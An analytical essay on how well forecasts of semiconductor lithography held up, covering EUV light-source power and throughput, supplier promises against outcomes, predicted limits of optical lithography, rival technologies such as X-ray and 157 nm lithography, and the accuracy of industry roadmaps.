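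XTREME, a German company, had abandoned droplets and made its plasma with an electric discharge between two spinning, tin-coated discs. In SPIE's *Making extreme-UV light sources a reality*, it called the droplet method's unsolved problems "primarily challenges of physics" and described its own as engineering problems. Cymer's Nigel Farrar said of his company's droplets in 2012, "It is not physics; it is engineering." XTREME also warned that a droplet source would draw about a megawatt, which it considered too much for a factory. That power estimate was roughly right, but chipmakers still bought the droplet-based machines.

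### From watts to wafers

A machine's throughput follows from a short formula:

time per wafer = exposure energy / power at the wafer + overhead

The exposure energy is the resist's dose, in millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²), times the exposed area. The overhead is the time the machine spends moving and aligning the wafer. In the same 2006 handbook as Bakshi's *EUV Source Technology*, Kazuya Ota and colleagues worked through a case from 2004. They assumed a dose of 5 mJ/cm², or 2.9 joules for a 300 mm wafer, and a 115 W source, which puts 0.32 W on the wafer. The exposure then takes 9 seconds. With 27 seconds of overhead, each wafer takes 36 seconds, so the machine prints 100 an hour.

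By 2017 the assumptions had changed. Fomenkov and colleagues also aimed for 100 wafers an hour, but assumed a dose of about 20 mJ/cm² and a machine that exposes wafers 60 percent of the time. Their figures imply an exposure energy of 11.9 joules and an overhead of 14.4 seconds per wafer. The table applies these two values to other source powers.

| Source power | Dose (mJ/cm²) | Exposure time | Wafers per hour |
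|---|---|---|---|
| 10 W | 20 | 432 s | 8 |
| 55 W | 20 | 79 s | 39 |
| 100 W | 20 | 43 s | 63 |
| 250 W | 20 | 17 s | 114 |
| 250 W | 40 | 35 s | 74 |
| 500 W | 40 | 17 s | 114 |

These results are close to ASML's reported six or seven wafers an hour at 10 W and 40 at 55 W, and to its design target of 125 at 250 W.

A rough comparison with DUV shows why 8 wafers an hour was far too slow and about 120 was enough. In 2016 an EUV machine cost more than twice as much as an average DUV scanner, and an advanced DUV scanner printed about 250 wafers an hour. For the price of one EUV machine, a chipmaker could buy two DUV scanners and finish about 125 layers an hour with quadruple patterning (2 × 250 / 4). This leaves out the extra masks and etching that quadruple patterning needs, which would favour EUV. EUV was therefore competitive on the most difficult layers at 250 W, but about 15 times too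 slow at 10 W.

Doubling the dose doubles the exposure time unless the source power also doubles. Resist makers could not simply offer a more sensitive resist. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a DUV photon, so a given dose contains far fewer photons. Photons arrive at random, and when few arrive, their number varies noticeably from one spot to the next. This variation, called shot noise, leaves ragged lines and badly formed holes, and a higher dose reduces it.

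Partly for this reason, the required power kept rising. ASML, Canon and Nikon issued their first joint requirement, 47 to 120 W, in February 2002 and settled on 115 W a year later. The requirement had reached 180 W by October 2009, and by 2011 ASML was designing its production machine for 250 W. The fourfold rise in the dose would have raised the requirement from 115 W to 460 W if engineers had not also cut the overhead nearly in half.

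Lammers writes in *EUV Remains Elusive* that critics of EUV had argued for a decade that the industry's roadmap assumed unrealistically sensitive resists. In 2012 Yan Borodovsky, who led advanced lithography at Intel, estimated that contact holes would need a dose of 60 to 70 mJ/cm² and more than 1,000 W of power. He was right that the dose would be higher than the roadmap assumed. SemiWiki gives about 40 mJ/cm² as the dose that chipmakers now aim for to keep throughput acceptable. But they began production with about a quarter of the power he said they would need, so his requirement, itself a forecast, was too high.

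### Fifty watts, four times

Suppliers reported about 50 W in 2004, 2009, 2012 and 2013, and meant something different nearly every time.

The first report came from a workshop in Japan in November 2004. XTREME had generated 400 W of EUV light with an electric discharge and estimated that a scanner could collect 50 W of it. Philips Extreme estimated about the same for its own source, according to *EUV Source Power Reported Up* (2004). The requirements at the time were 10 W for the first prototypes in 2005, 30 W for the second round in 2007 and 115 W for production in 2009. Bakshi, who chaired the workshop, marked the 2005 and 2007 requirements "no problems" and wrote that power had become "a lesser concern". The symposium's organisers ranked masks, component lifetime and resists as the leading problems and listed power among the unranked problems. By 2011, the light source was again the chief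 obstacle, according to the ITRS lithography group.

In October 2009 Cymer reported 50 W from tin droplets. Endo compared this with the 180 W requirement and still counted power scaling, up to 400 W, among the problems that were "basically solved". One of his slides shows a laser whose output he equated with 100 W of EUV light at the intermediate focus. The laser had run for an hour in bursts of 1.6 milliseconds separated by pauses of 14.4 milliseconds, a duty cycle of 10 percent, so the equivalent averaged over the hour would have been 10 W. Short bursts can make a source look more capable than it would be in continuous operation, because the optics have time to cool between them.

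The 2012 figure was 50 W over five hours at a duty cycle of 40 percent. One lithographer told Lammers that a scanner needs the source on 80 to 90 percent of the time, which made this a 25 W source in practice. *Cymer pushes high-yielding EUV source to 55W* (2013) reports that in March 2013 Cymer finally ran a source at 40 W for six hours and at 55 W for one hour, with the high duty cycle and steady dose that scanners need.

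All four were suppliers' test results. Light sources at customers' sites produced 1 to 2 W in mid-2011 and 10 W a year later. In July 2013 ASML's chief executive said that the source was "routinely" running at 55 W, according to *ASML customers 'intensify' EUV development* (2013). Nine months later Matteo Martini, an outside commentator, wrote in Nanowerk's *The long and tortuous path of EUV lithography to full production* (2014) that power was still at 10 to 15 W. Both could be true, because the older machines at customers' sites never got the new source and the first machines of the next model were only then starting up. The table below separates these results by kind.

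| Date | Estimated, part-time or unspecified | Sustained in the laboratory | On customers' machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2004 | 50 W | – | – |
| October 2009 | 50 W | – | – |
| Mid-2011 | – | – | 1–2 W |
| Mid-2012 | 50 W | 30 W | 10 W |
| March 2013 | – | 55 W | – |
| Early 2014 | – | – | 10–15 W |
| Mid-2014 | – | – | over 40 W |
| February 2015 | – | – | over 90 W |
| Early 2016 | – | 210 W | – |
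| 2017 | 375 W | 250 W | – |
| February 2026 | – | 1,000 W | 600 W |

Someone who read only the first column in 2009 would have concluded that the source had reached more than a quarter of its target power. Two years later, the source on customers' machines had reached about 1 percent of the target. By 2017, Fomenkov and colleagues included a result in their chart of progress only if the source had held its power within the dose specification for at least an hour.

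### Scoring the promises

In July 2011, Cymer was upgrading its installed sources to 11 W, and Cymer's David Brandt expected 80 W by the end of the year. XTREME promised 100 W by the same date, and ASML planned to ship a 250 W production machine in 2012. The analyst Dan Hutcheson told IEEE Spectrum (2011) that the light suppliers "haven't met any of their schedules". They missed these deadlines too. A year later, ASML expected 70 W by mid-2013. In early 2013, it was aiming for 70 wafers an hour by mid-2014, which required 105 W. That summer, it postponed its 250 W target to 2016.

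ASML then began to report wafers per day as well as watts. Customers had asked for 500 a day by the end of 2014, and one exposed 637 in a day that July. ASML's *Update on performance of NXE:3300B EUV system at customer site* (2014) called this "only a single data point", and ASML (2014) reported a second customer at about 600 in September. In February 2015 TSMC exposed 1,022 wafers in 24 hours with more than 90 W, according to ASML (2015). This averages about 43 wafers an hour, while ASML had promised 125 an hour for 2015 in its roadmap.

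The table gives each promise a wait ratio, which is the actual wait divided by the promised wait. It uses mid-2017 as the date sources reached 250 W. Where the record shows only that a source had passed a power level by a certain date, the table uses that date.

| Promised | Power | Due | Result when due | Reached by | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | 80 W | end of 2011 | 10 W | February 2015 | 8 |
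| July 2011 | 250 W | end of 2012 | about 50 W (laboratory) | 2017 (laboratory) | 4 |
| July 2012 | 70 W | mid-2013 | 55 W (laboratory) | February 2015 | 2.6 |
| March 2013 | 105 W | mid-2014 | over 40 W | early 2016 (laboratory) | 2.2 |
| July 2013 | 250 W | mid-2016 | 210 W (laboratory) | 2017 (laboratory) | 1.3 |
| February 2016 | 250 W | end of 2016 | over 200 W (laboratory) | 2017 (laboratory) | 1.6 |

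All six power forecasts were too early, as were the forecast production dates. The power forecasts improved, though, while the production forecasts barely did. The last two power targets were met about one year and half a year late, respectively. The errors would be larger if 250 W were counted only once customers' machines reached it, but the forecasts from 2013 and 2016 would still be far closer than those from 2011.

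### What finally worked

Source power is the product of four factors: the laser power that lands on the tin, the conversion efficiency, the share of the light that reaches the intermediate focus, and the share left after dose control. Dose control reduces power because pulses vary in strength, so a source has to run below its full output to make up for weak ones.

Fomenkov and colleagues give enough numbers to reconstruct what went wrong in 2011. The laser put about 8 kilowatts on the droplets, and 0.8 percent of that, or 64 W, became EUV light. Dose control reduced this by 45 percent to 35 W, and about 10 W of that, or 28 percent, reached the intermediate focus. Endo had estimated that 28 to 36 percent would get through, so his estimate of the collector and its surroundings was sound, but his conversion efficiencies were too high. Had the droplets matched even the lowest value from the tin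 plates, 2.5 percent, the same laser would have given 56 to 72 W before dose control. A small, dense droplet is a much worse target than a plate because it is narrower than the laser beam, so much of the pulse misses it.

The pre-pulse fixed this by turning the droplet into a wide, thin target. Cymer presented early results in 2011. By 2013 its development sources produced 50 W, with 12 kilowatts of laser power on the droplet, 2.5 percent efficiency, and only 30 percent of the output taken by dose control. A new laser supplying the amplifiers' starting pulse then made the main pulse two to three times more intense at its peak, and efficiency passed 5 percent. A fourth amplifier stage and stronger amplifiers raised the laser power above 20 kilowatts. In early 2016 a modified source held 210 W for an hour.

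Source power rose 21-fold, from 10 W to 210 W. Conversion efficiency contributed a factor of about 6, laser power at least 2.5, and better dose control most of the rest. The curve steepened because these gains came in the same few years and multiplied. In IEEE Spectrum's *EUV Lithography's Prospects Are Brightening*, Michael Lercel of ASML credited the fast progress of 2015 to "understanding the physics" of the pre-pulse. Funding also helped, since ASML had bought Cymer after what it considered a period of under-investment in EUV. The Japanese source maker Gigaphoton arrived at nearly the same approach. Its sales director, Alibrandi, wrote that it would reach 250 W by using a 23 kilowatt laser and raising efficiency from about 3 to 5 percent.

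Someone who extrapolated the trend in source power in 2011 instead of trusting the suppliers would have made a worse forecast than theirs. The best laser-driven tin source produced 3 W in early 2005, and customers had 10 W by the end of 2011. At that growth rate, sources would have reached 250 W around 2029. ASML had forecast 2012 or 2013, and sources reached 250 W in 2017. The 3 W and 10 W figures are not strictly comparable, but no reasonable correction would make the trend predict a twentyfold gain in five years. Cymer also had a precedent for optimism, because the power of its DUV lasers had grown from 1 W to 120 W. That growth was a good guide to how far EUV source power could rise, but it didn't help predict when.

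### One component and the date of the whole machine

In 2011 ASML's chief scientist, Bill Arnold, said that all the parts of the preproduction machine moved as fast as they needed to, but "we don't have enough light yet". The machine's completion date depended on the light source, which still needed to improve 25-fold. Someone who counted the parts that were ready might have thought the machine was nearly finished.

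The light source's low power also held back work on other parts of the technology. Greg McIntyre of the Belgian research centre Imec said in 2016 that the rise in power had stimulated work on masks, resists and pellicles, the thin films that protect a mask from dust. Some of the delay that seems to come from masks or resists may therefore have been caused by the light source.

The shortage of source power explains only part of the delay. ASML reached 250 W in 2017, and *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moores Law* describes the new source as one of the main advances behind higher throughput. The first products made with EUV came two years later, so the source accounts for at most four of the six years between the first production machine and the first products. The machines were also often unavailable. In 2016 those at customers' sites were producing wafers 70 to 80 percent of the time, against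 a goal of 95 percent for DUV. Chipmakers also plan a new generation years ahead. Moreover, 250 W was not a physical requirement for using EUV. ASML's chief executive had predicted in 2013 that customers would use it for at least one critical layer even if throughput stayed at 40 wafers an hour, but they waited because multiple patterning was still cheaper or safer.

In 2011, the required power was about 25 times what customers' machines sustained, and suppliers were promising to close most of the gap in six months. The ratio of required to sustained power was the useful quantity for a forecaster at the time. By early 2016, the laboratory source was within a factor of 1.25 of the target, its developers understood why it had improved, and their projected dates had become roughly reliable.

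### From 250 to 1,000 watts

ASML's most powerful source in industrial use now produces 600 W. In February 2026 the company demonstrated 1,000 W, and Michael Purvis, its lead technologist for EUV sources, said the system could sustain that power under customers' operating requirements (Evertiq, 2026). ASML plans to have the 1,000 W source ready for mass production by 2030, according to Heise's *EUV Lithography*.

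*ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the new source fires at 100,000 droplets a second instead of 60,000, with stronger laser pulses and an additional pulse to shape each droplet. Dividing power by droplet rate gives 10 millijoules of EUV light per droplet for both the old and new sources. Between 2011 and 2017, engineers had raised that figure from 0.2 to 5 millijoules while the droplet rate stayed nearly constant. The latest gain comes from using more droplets, and the better pulses seem to have prevented each droplet from producing less light.

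2030 is a cautious date by the standards of the earlier record. The remaining gain is a factor of 1.7, and the laboratory result already meets customers' conditions. ASML has allowed about four years to bring that result to customers, whereas the 40 W that Cymer sustained in March 2013 reached them by mid-2014. An ASML spokesperson told van Gerven that no obstacles remained to industrialising the source. Endo said something similar in 2010, but was extrapolating from part-time operation and tin plates.

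The promised throughput is less certain than the power. ASML expects 330 wafers an hour, up from 220 today, TechSpot reports. By the throughput formula, the new source could account for that whole increase only if the overhead were less than three seconds per wafer, but the 2017 figures imply 14 seconds. ASML is probably counting on faster wafer handling as well, so the forecast again depends on more than one component.

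Other companies want to replace the tin droplets, some of them with particle accelerators. ASML is staying with droplets, according to *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (Shilov, 2026). *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a Chinese start-up demonstrated a 15 W prototype source in October 2026. ASML's customers had sources of about the same power in early 2014.

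## Forecasts about the technologies EUV competed with

EUV is one case, and people remember it partly because it was so late. Over the same decades, chipmakers considered many other ways to print finer patterns, including new methods such as X-ray lithography and extensions of optical lithography, the established method of printing with visible or ultraviolet light. Experts published dates and limits for both, and they generally expected too much of the new methods and too little of optical lithography.

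### The predicted end of optical lithography

In 1977 experts began to predict with confidence that optical lithography would soon reach its limit. They were still predicting this in the 1990s, when Rebecca Henderson, then at MIT, investigated why. For *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994), Henderson drew on 18 months of fieldwork among the companies that made lithography machines. She interviewed more than 100 people, most for about two hours, and collected the research costs and sales of every commercial development project from 1962 to 1986. She asked participants to correct her draft histories, then compared the predicted limits with what the machines achieved.

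The early predictions came from the Rayleigh formula. In the late 1970s machines used light of 436 nm and had a numerical aperture of 0.167, and experts took k1 to be about 1. That gives a resolution of 2.6 micrometres. They thought light much below 240 nm would be impractical, so the best that optical lithography could ever do was

1.0 × 240 nm / 0.167 ≈ 1,440 nm, or 1.44 micrometres.

Chipmakers would soon want finer features than that, and experts expected X-rays or electron beams to take over before 1990. (Henderson calls the 240 nm light the "i-line", a name that belongs to 365 nm. With 365 nm the limit would have been 2.2 micrometres, and the forecast even worse.)

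The Rayleigh formula itself has held up. The experts went wrong by treating the numerical aperture and k1 as fixed.

An aperture of 0.167 was close to the maximum for one design, a scanning machine that focused light with curved mirrors. Machines with glass lenses, which could have larger apertures, appeared in 1978. Experts thought lens-making had little room left to improve, but the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon entered the business in the early 1980s and made a series of breakthroughs.

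There was also an argument that larger lenses would be useless. A larger aperture reduces the depth of focus, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp. The depth of focus is about 0.5 × wavelength / aperture², and chipmakers wanted it to be three times the resolution. That requirement gives

0.5 × wavelength / aperture² = 3 × wavelength / aperture, so aperture = 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.167.

Two apparently separate arguments led to the same number, which probably made it more convincing. But the factor of three was only what chipmakers were used to. They worked harder to control focus, and by the early 1990s the leading chipmakers needed a ratio of about one, which allows an aperture of 0.5.

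The last assumption was a k1 of 1, which reflected the resists, masks and process control of the late 1970s. These all improved, and by 1994 k1 had fallen to about 0.8 in production and 0.5 in research.

The table shows how the limit moves as these assumptions change. The last row uses the values for water-filled DUV machines.

| Assumptions | Wavelength | Aperture | k1 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
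| Machines of the late 1970s | 436 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 micrometres |
| Limit predicted at the time | 240 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 micrometres |
| Larger lens | 240 nm | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.48 micrometres |
| Larger lens and better process | 240 nm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 micrometres |
| Water-filled machines | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.25 | 0.036 micrometres |

The final limit is 40 times finer than the predicted one. The larger aperture accounts for a factor of 8 and the lower k1 for a factor of 4. Shorter wavelengths contributed a factor of only 1.24 beyond what experts had already allowed for, although the experts had considered them the only practical way forward.

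After explaining in her paper why estimates of optical lithography's limits were unreliable, Henderson used one to make her own forecast. Experts in 1994 put the limit at about 0.2 micrometres, and from this she inferred that another technology would replace optical lithography in the most advanced chips within three to four years. The change took 25 years.

### Why practice passed for physics

Henderson's explanation is that engineers had spent years refining one design, and what they knew about its lenses, resists and users had become so familiar that nobody stated it as an assumption or checked it. When they put the usual values into a formula from optics, the result looked like a physical limit.

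She adds that the mistake could easily have gone unnoticed. If X-rays had taken over on schedule, it would have looked as though wavelengths had shortened steadily until the old method reached its limit, and the formula would have seemed to confirm this. Such predictions can also come true because people believe them, since companies that expect a technology to end will invest in its successor.

We can't use the study to estimate how often predicted limits fail, because Henderson chose a technology already known for outlasting them. Some limits do hold. In optical lithography, k1 can't fall below 0.25, and the numerical aperture can't exceed the refractive index of the material between the lens and the wafer, which is 1.44 for water. Neisser and Wurm (2012), in *ITRS lithography roadmap*, calculated from these two constants that 193 nm light in water can't resolve a half-pitch below about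 34 nm in one exposure. Chipmakers have used multiple patterning to get around that limit, but they haven't broken it.

### X-rays

X-ray proximity lithography shines X-rays through a mask held just above the wafer, with no lens between them. In the early 1980s, it was the leading candidate to succeed optical lithography. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on it. Henderson quotes the trade press, which called it "Optical's Heir" in 1982 and, more cautiously, "Wave of the Future?" in 1989.

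Engineers designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, about where they expected optical machines to stop. By 1994 optical machines had improved so much that a replacement had to print features of 0.1 micrometres. This made X-ray masks especially hard to make, because the pattern on the mask has to be as fine as the pattern on the chip. An optical mask can be five times that size because the machine shrinks the image. X-ray mask makers also could not use ordinary mask materials, because X-rays pass through them.

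Expectations for X-ray lithography remained high in 1998, when an account of Japan's ASET programme for the symposium of AVS, a society for vacuum science, described X-rays as having "enough potential" for mass production from 250 nm down to 70 nm. But VerWey reports that IBM and the Japanese telephone company NTT gave up on X-rays when they concluded they could not solve the mask problems. Canon announced in late 2000 that it would stop too, and the ITRS lithography group removed X-rays from its list in 2003.

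Henderson's explanation stresses how much optical lithography improved. In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (2016), Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor, who study business strategy, put more weight on the masks and resists that X-rays needed and never got. The two explanations fit together, since X-ray masks had to meet much looser requirements in 1980 than in 1994.

### The ranking of 1997

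By the mid-1990s the industry had several candidates to succeed optical lithography. SEMATECH, the research consortium, hoped to narrow them down with a "data-driven decision" by late 1997, according to *Potentials and Challenges for Lithography Beyond 193 nm Optics* (1997). That year its task force named X-ray proximity, electron projection and ion projection as the most likely successors. EUV came fourth but is the only one of the four to have reached high-volume manufacturing.

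The choice was no clearer a year later. A workshop in December 1998 examined the same four technologies, and masks were a severe problem for all of them. A contributor to the trade magazine *Autumn99 perspective* (1999) pointed out that chipmakers might need a complete supply of the new masks within five years. The contributor imagined being head of research at a mask company and wrote, "I wouldn't know what to work on." Every candidate also had corporate backers, so backing was no guide to which to choose. Semiconductor Digest listed Siemens behind ion beams, Lucent behind electron projection, IBM and Mitsubishi behind X-rays, and Intel behind EUV.

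Electron projection sends a broad beam of electrons through a mask made of thin membranes. An older method, electron-beam writing, draws the pattern directly with a narrow beam and can take ten hours per wafer. Mask makers use it, but it never became a way to mass-produce chips. ASML had a joint venture with the American equipment maker Applied Materials to build an electron projection machine. It dissolved the venture in early 2001, VerWey reports, because the method was slow and EUV could serve more generations of chips. Nikon continued, and in 2001 the ITRS lithography group listed electron projection as an option for the 65 nm node in 2007. Nikon gave up in 2005 because the machine would never be fast enough. Ion projection had support in only one region of the world in 2001, and the ITRS group dropped it in 2003 together with X-rays.

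The ranking may have been a fair judgement of which methods were most advanced in 1997, when X-ray lithography had a long head start over EUV. But ASML chose EUV partly for its potential to print smaller features over time, which a ranking by readiness would not have reflected.

Chipmakers needed none of the four technologies as soon as they had expected. In 1997 SEMATECH expected the 130 nm generation to arrive in 2003, by a path that was "not obvious". Adner and Kapoor report that machines using 248 nm light, on sale since 1988, reached 130 nm in 2001.

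### 157 nm light

The most conventional plan was to shorten the wavelength again, from 193 to 157 nm, as a bridge until one of the new methods was ready. Rothschild, Bloomstein and colleagues (1999), in *157 nm*, described 157 nm lithography as "rapidly emerging as the industry-preferred technology" to follow 193 nm. In 2001 the ITRS lithography group listed it for the 90 and 65 nm nodes, due in 2004 and 2007. By 2003 the industry expected to switch in 2007, according to *Lens problems scupper 157nm* (2003).

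Ordinary lens glass absorbs too much light at 157 nm, so the lenses had to be made from calcium fluoride crystals. Engineers thought this difficult but feasible. When they tested prototype machines, however, they found double refraction, in which a crystal splits light into two rays according to its polarisation (the direction in which the wave vibrates). Hofman (2023) explains in the ASML article *How immersion lithography saved Moore’s Law* that the effect was inherent in calcium fluoride and far exceeded what the machines could tolerate. The 157 nm masks also lacked an affordable protective film.

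In May 2003 Intel announced that it would skip 157 nm and use 193 nm light for the chips it planned for 2007. Equipment companies had by then invested billions of dollars in 157 nm, according to *Intel Skipping Over Lithography Tool Generation* (Berniker, 2003), and Intel's decision gave them less reason to invest more. By early 2004 the technology appeared dead, which Semiconductor Digest's *Semiconductor industry ready to take 193-nanometer plunge* attributes to a lack of investment in calcium fluoride. *193 nm Immersion Litho Continues to Pass Industry Scrutiny, Symposium Finds* (2004) reports that the Japanese joint venture Selete was still installing a 157 nm machine that August. Forecasts about a technology that fades out like this are hard to score because it has no clear end date.

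A few people had foreseen problems with moving to shorter optical wavelengths. Around 1999, Semiconductor Digest's *So many options, so little time* warned that there might be "no place for 157nm" if 193 nm light reached 70 nm features and EUV started there. EUV did not start there, but 193 nm light alone made 157 nm unnecessary. In an April 2003 talk, Levinson (2003) predicted, with a "maybe", that no optical lithography would follow below 157 nm. Masks for those shorter wavelengths would have to be made of calcium fluoride, which expands 38 times as much as fused silica when it warms. He said this left the industry to either work very close to the resolution limit of its optics or adopt a radically new method. The industry worked close to that limit for about 15 years and then adopted EUV.

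### Immersion

Immersion lithography, which displaced 157 nm lithography, was missing from the ITRS lithography group's 2001 list. It fills the gap between the lens and the wafer with a film of water. Microscope makers had used immersion for centuries, and IBM had described it for lithography in the 1980s. Water shortens the wavelength of 193 nm light to 193 / 1.44 ≈ 134 nm, so the light can print finer patterns than 157 nm light in air. Chipmakers could also keep their existing masks, resists and lens materials.

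Hofman dates ASML's interest to December 2001, when its researcher Jan Mulkens attended a conference on 157 nm lithography where the discussion turned to water. Mulkens recalls that people found the idea odd because they associated water with splashes and bubbles. Bubbles under the lens and droplets escaping onto the wafer did cause defects, and engineers controlled them with a ring around the last lens element that held the water in place. ASML had images from a prototype by autumn 2003, and TSMC had made working chips on early machines by the end of 2004. In 2006, about five years after the conference, ASML introduced a model for volume production that printed 122 wafers an hour.

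Forecasters soon noticed immersion, and in 2003 the ITRS lithography group called the decision about it perhaps the most significant one ahead. Hogan's *Forum Suggests Lithography Driven to Drink* reports that more than 350 people from 120 companies met in Los Angeles in January 2004 to compare the options, and picked 193 nm immersion for manufacturing in 2007 and 2009. The 2006 machine arrived in time for that schedule. IEEE Spectrum described the choice as conservative because immersion required much smaller changes to the manufacturing process than its rivals.

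In 2003 the ITRS lithography group underestimated how far immersion lithography would go. It thought that 193 nm light could reach the 45 nm node, and that optical lithography could get close to the 32 nm node only by using 157 nm light in a liquid. Researchers never found a suitable liquid for 157 nm light. Neisser and Wurm report that by 2012 factories were producing chips at the 32 nm node with 193 nm immersion and double patterning.

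### New methods against extensions

The table sets the main forecasts side by side.

| Kind | Technology | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | X-ray proximity | Late 1970s: could replace optical before 1990 | Cancelled |
| New | Electron-beam writing | Late 1970s: could replace optical before 1990 | Used for masks, never for mass production of chips |
| New | Ion projection | 1997: among the three most likely successors | Cancelled |
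| New | Electron projection | 2001: option for 2007 | Cancelled in 2005 |
| New | 157 nm light | By 2003: production in 2007 | Cancelled |
| New | EUV | 1997: first chips in 2007 | First products in 2019 |
| Extension | Optical lithography | Late 1970s: limit of 1.44 micrometres | Limit of 0.036 micrometres |
| Extension | Optical lithography | 1994: replaced by 1998 | Unreplaced until 2019 |
| Extension | 248 nm light | 1991: limit of 250 nm | 130 nm in 2001 |
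| Extension | 193 nm light | 1990s: replaced by 2006 | Immersion machines in high demand in 2023 |
| Extension | 193 nm immersion | 2003: reaches the 45 nm node | 32 nm node by 2012, with double patterning |

Every new method was late or cancelled, and every extension did better than forecast. But many of these rows describe the same event, because when optical lithography lasts longer than forecast, its successor misses its own forecast. The pattern is therefore less impressive than it looks.

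Delays to a new technology also helped the old one improve, because the industry moved research money back to it, as Adner and Kapoor describe. The 1991 roadmap put the limit of 248 nm light at 250 nm, on the expectation that 193 nm machines would arrive in 1996. When problems with the resist delayed those machines, the industry lowered the limit to 150 nm in its 1997 roadmap and 130 nm in 1999, and paid for the work needed to reach it. Work on a new technology can also help the old one directly. Some of the research on calcium fluoride for 157 nm lithography led to better lenses for 193 nm machines.

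The sorting is also debatable. The table lists 157 nm light as new, but the ITRS lithography group classed it as optical lithography, which would make it an extension that failed. Anyone with enough freedom to sort the cases after the outcomes are known could classify the successes as extensions.

### Cases that leave no delay

Adner and Kapoor offer a better test because they studied every new generation of lithography machine that went on sale between 1972 and 2009, ten in all, instead of picking famous cases. They measured how long each took to outsell the previous leader, and estimated how much else had to change by counting articles about mask and resist problems in a trade journal. All five generations that could largely reuse existing masks and resists took the lead, in two to seven years. Of the five that needed new ones, 248 nm and 193 nm light took 11 years each, and electron-beam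 writing, X-rays and 157 nm light never took the lead.

There are only ten cases, and the industry experts who confirmed the sorting already knew how each had turned out. Still, a forecaster could have applied this test in 2003, because immersion kept the existing masks and resists and 157 nm did not. That difference doesn't depend on which of the two is called an extension.

Old technologies do not always have room to improve. In six of the ten contests on the same list, the incumbent improved little after its challenger arrived. The mirror-based scanners of the late 1970s were near their limits, but experts were wrong to predict the same of optical lithography as a whole, because the machines that replaced the scanners were also optical.

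Even this list omits some failures. Adner and Kapoor left out electron and ion projection because nobody ever sold a machine that used them. Omitting failures affects any average. The median time to take the lead was five years among the seven generations that succeeded. Including the three that were sold and failed raises it to nine years. Adding the two projection methods raises it to 11, and the mean is then undefined because a cancelled technology has no finite delay.

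The wait ratios for EUV have the same gap, because they measure how late a technology was only if it arrived. Someone who doubled every promised wait in 1997 would have done well on EUV but badly on the three candidates ranked above it, which never arrived. A forecast for any of the four needed a probability of cancellation as well as a date.

Forecasters can just as easily put too much weight on optical lithography's record of outlasting its rivals. In *Forecasting Optical Lithography*, Donis Flagello of Nikon noted that factories were using immersion to print features a twentieth of the light's wavelength, and that "nobody predicted this". Many rival technologies had been promoted as superior and failed. Flagello thought EUV was continuing that trend and called its economic value questionable, but it went into production anyway. When he made this argument, Nikon had abandoned EUV and was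 still selling optical machines.

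## How accurate the industry roadmaps were

Besides lithography machines, the roadmap tables gave values for half-pitch, transistor gates, clock frequency, supply voltage, wafer size and much else, usually 15 years ahead. Later editions restated the same quantities for the same years, and their starting values show roughly what chipmakers had achieved by then, so one can score each row separately. Accuracy varied greatly. The committee's half-pitch dates were rarely more than two years off, but some of its clock frequencies for 2010 were more than four times too high.

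In what follows, an optimistic forecast promised more progress than chipmakers delivered by the date, and a pessimistic one promised less.

### Half-pitch

The 1992 and 1994 roadmaps assumed that each step, a reduction of the half-pitch to 0.7 times its previous size, would take three years. Starting from 350 nm in 1995, that pace gives 250 nm in 1998, 180 nm in 2001 and 130 nm in 2004. DRAM makers later dated these nodes to 1998, 2000 and 2002. The forecast was right for the first step, one year too late for the second and two years too late for the third, because the industry had begun to take a step every two years.

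The committee noticed the faster pace while preparing the 1999 edition. It moved 180 nm forward by a year, to 1999, but left 130 nm in 2002 and put 100 nm in 2005, according to the 2000 update of the ITRS. In that update, the committee decided the two-year pace would last through 2001 and moved 130 nm to that year. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001) kept the new date and put 100 nm in 2003. The DRAM makers' count later returned both nodes to their earlier dates, 2002 for 130 nm and 2005 for 100 nm.

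In 2000 the committee also considered three scenarios for the years after 2001, all of which returned to a three-year pace. The slowest had the industry reaching 100 nm in 2005, the middle one had it reaching 100 nm in 2004, and the most aggressive had it reaching 90 nm in 2004. The committee based its updated tables only on the most aggressive scenario, which it labelled the "best-case opportunity", and in 2001 it kept those dates.

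Allan (2010), in *2009 ITRS ORTC Technology Trends*, gives the half-pitches that DRAM makers reached, smoothed into a steady trend: 103 nm in 2004, 68 nm in 2007 and 45 nm in 2010. The middle scenario was therefore the closest for 2004, and the aggressive one matched the 2010 figure exactly. By then the slower schedule from 1999 was clearly too pessimistic, since it predicted 50 nm in 2011 and DRAM makers had passed that in about 2009.

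The 2001 forecast of 45 nm in 2010 was correct, but partly by luck, because two errors cancelled out. The committee started its schedule at 130 nm in 2001, which was a year too early, and then allowed three years per step when DRAM makers took slightly less.

### Node names and real dimensions

The 2001 edition also put 32 nm in 2013 and 22 nm in 2016. These dates look much too late if judged by the node names companies used to sell their processors. Allan lists those names beside the half-pitch of the first metal layer.

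| Name of the process | Year | Half-pitch | Date for the named length in the 2001 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "45 nm" | 2007 | 76 nm | 2010 |
| "32 nm" | 2009 | 54 nm | 2013 |
| "22 nm" | 2011 (planned) | 38 nm | 2016 |

Judged by the names of their process generations, processor makers were three years ahead of the roadmap in 2007, four in 2009 and about to be five in 2011. But Allan, using physical lengths, dated their arrival at 45 nm to 2010, which was on schedule, so their whole lead came from the names.

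Memory makers' process names were closer to the actual dimensions, so memory is a better test of the roadmaps. Flash memory, which keeps data without power, had a half-pitch of 38 nm in 2009 and passed 45 nm slightly before DRAM did. Neisser and Wurm reported that factories had reached the 32 nm node by 2012, a year before the date in the 2001 roadmap.

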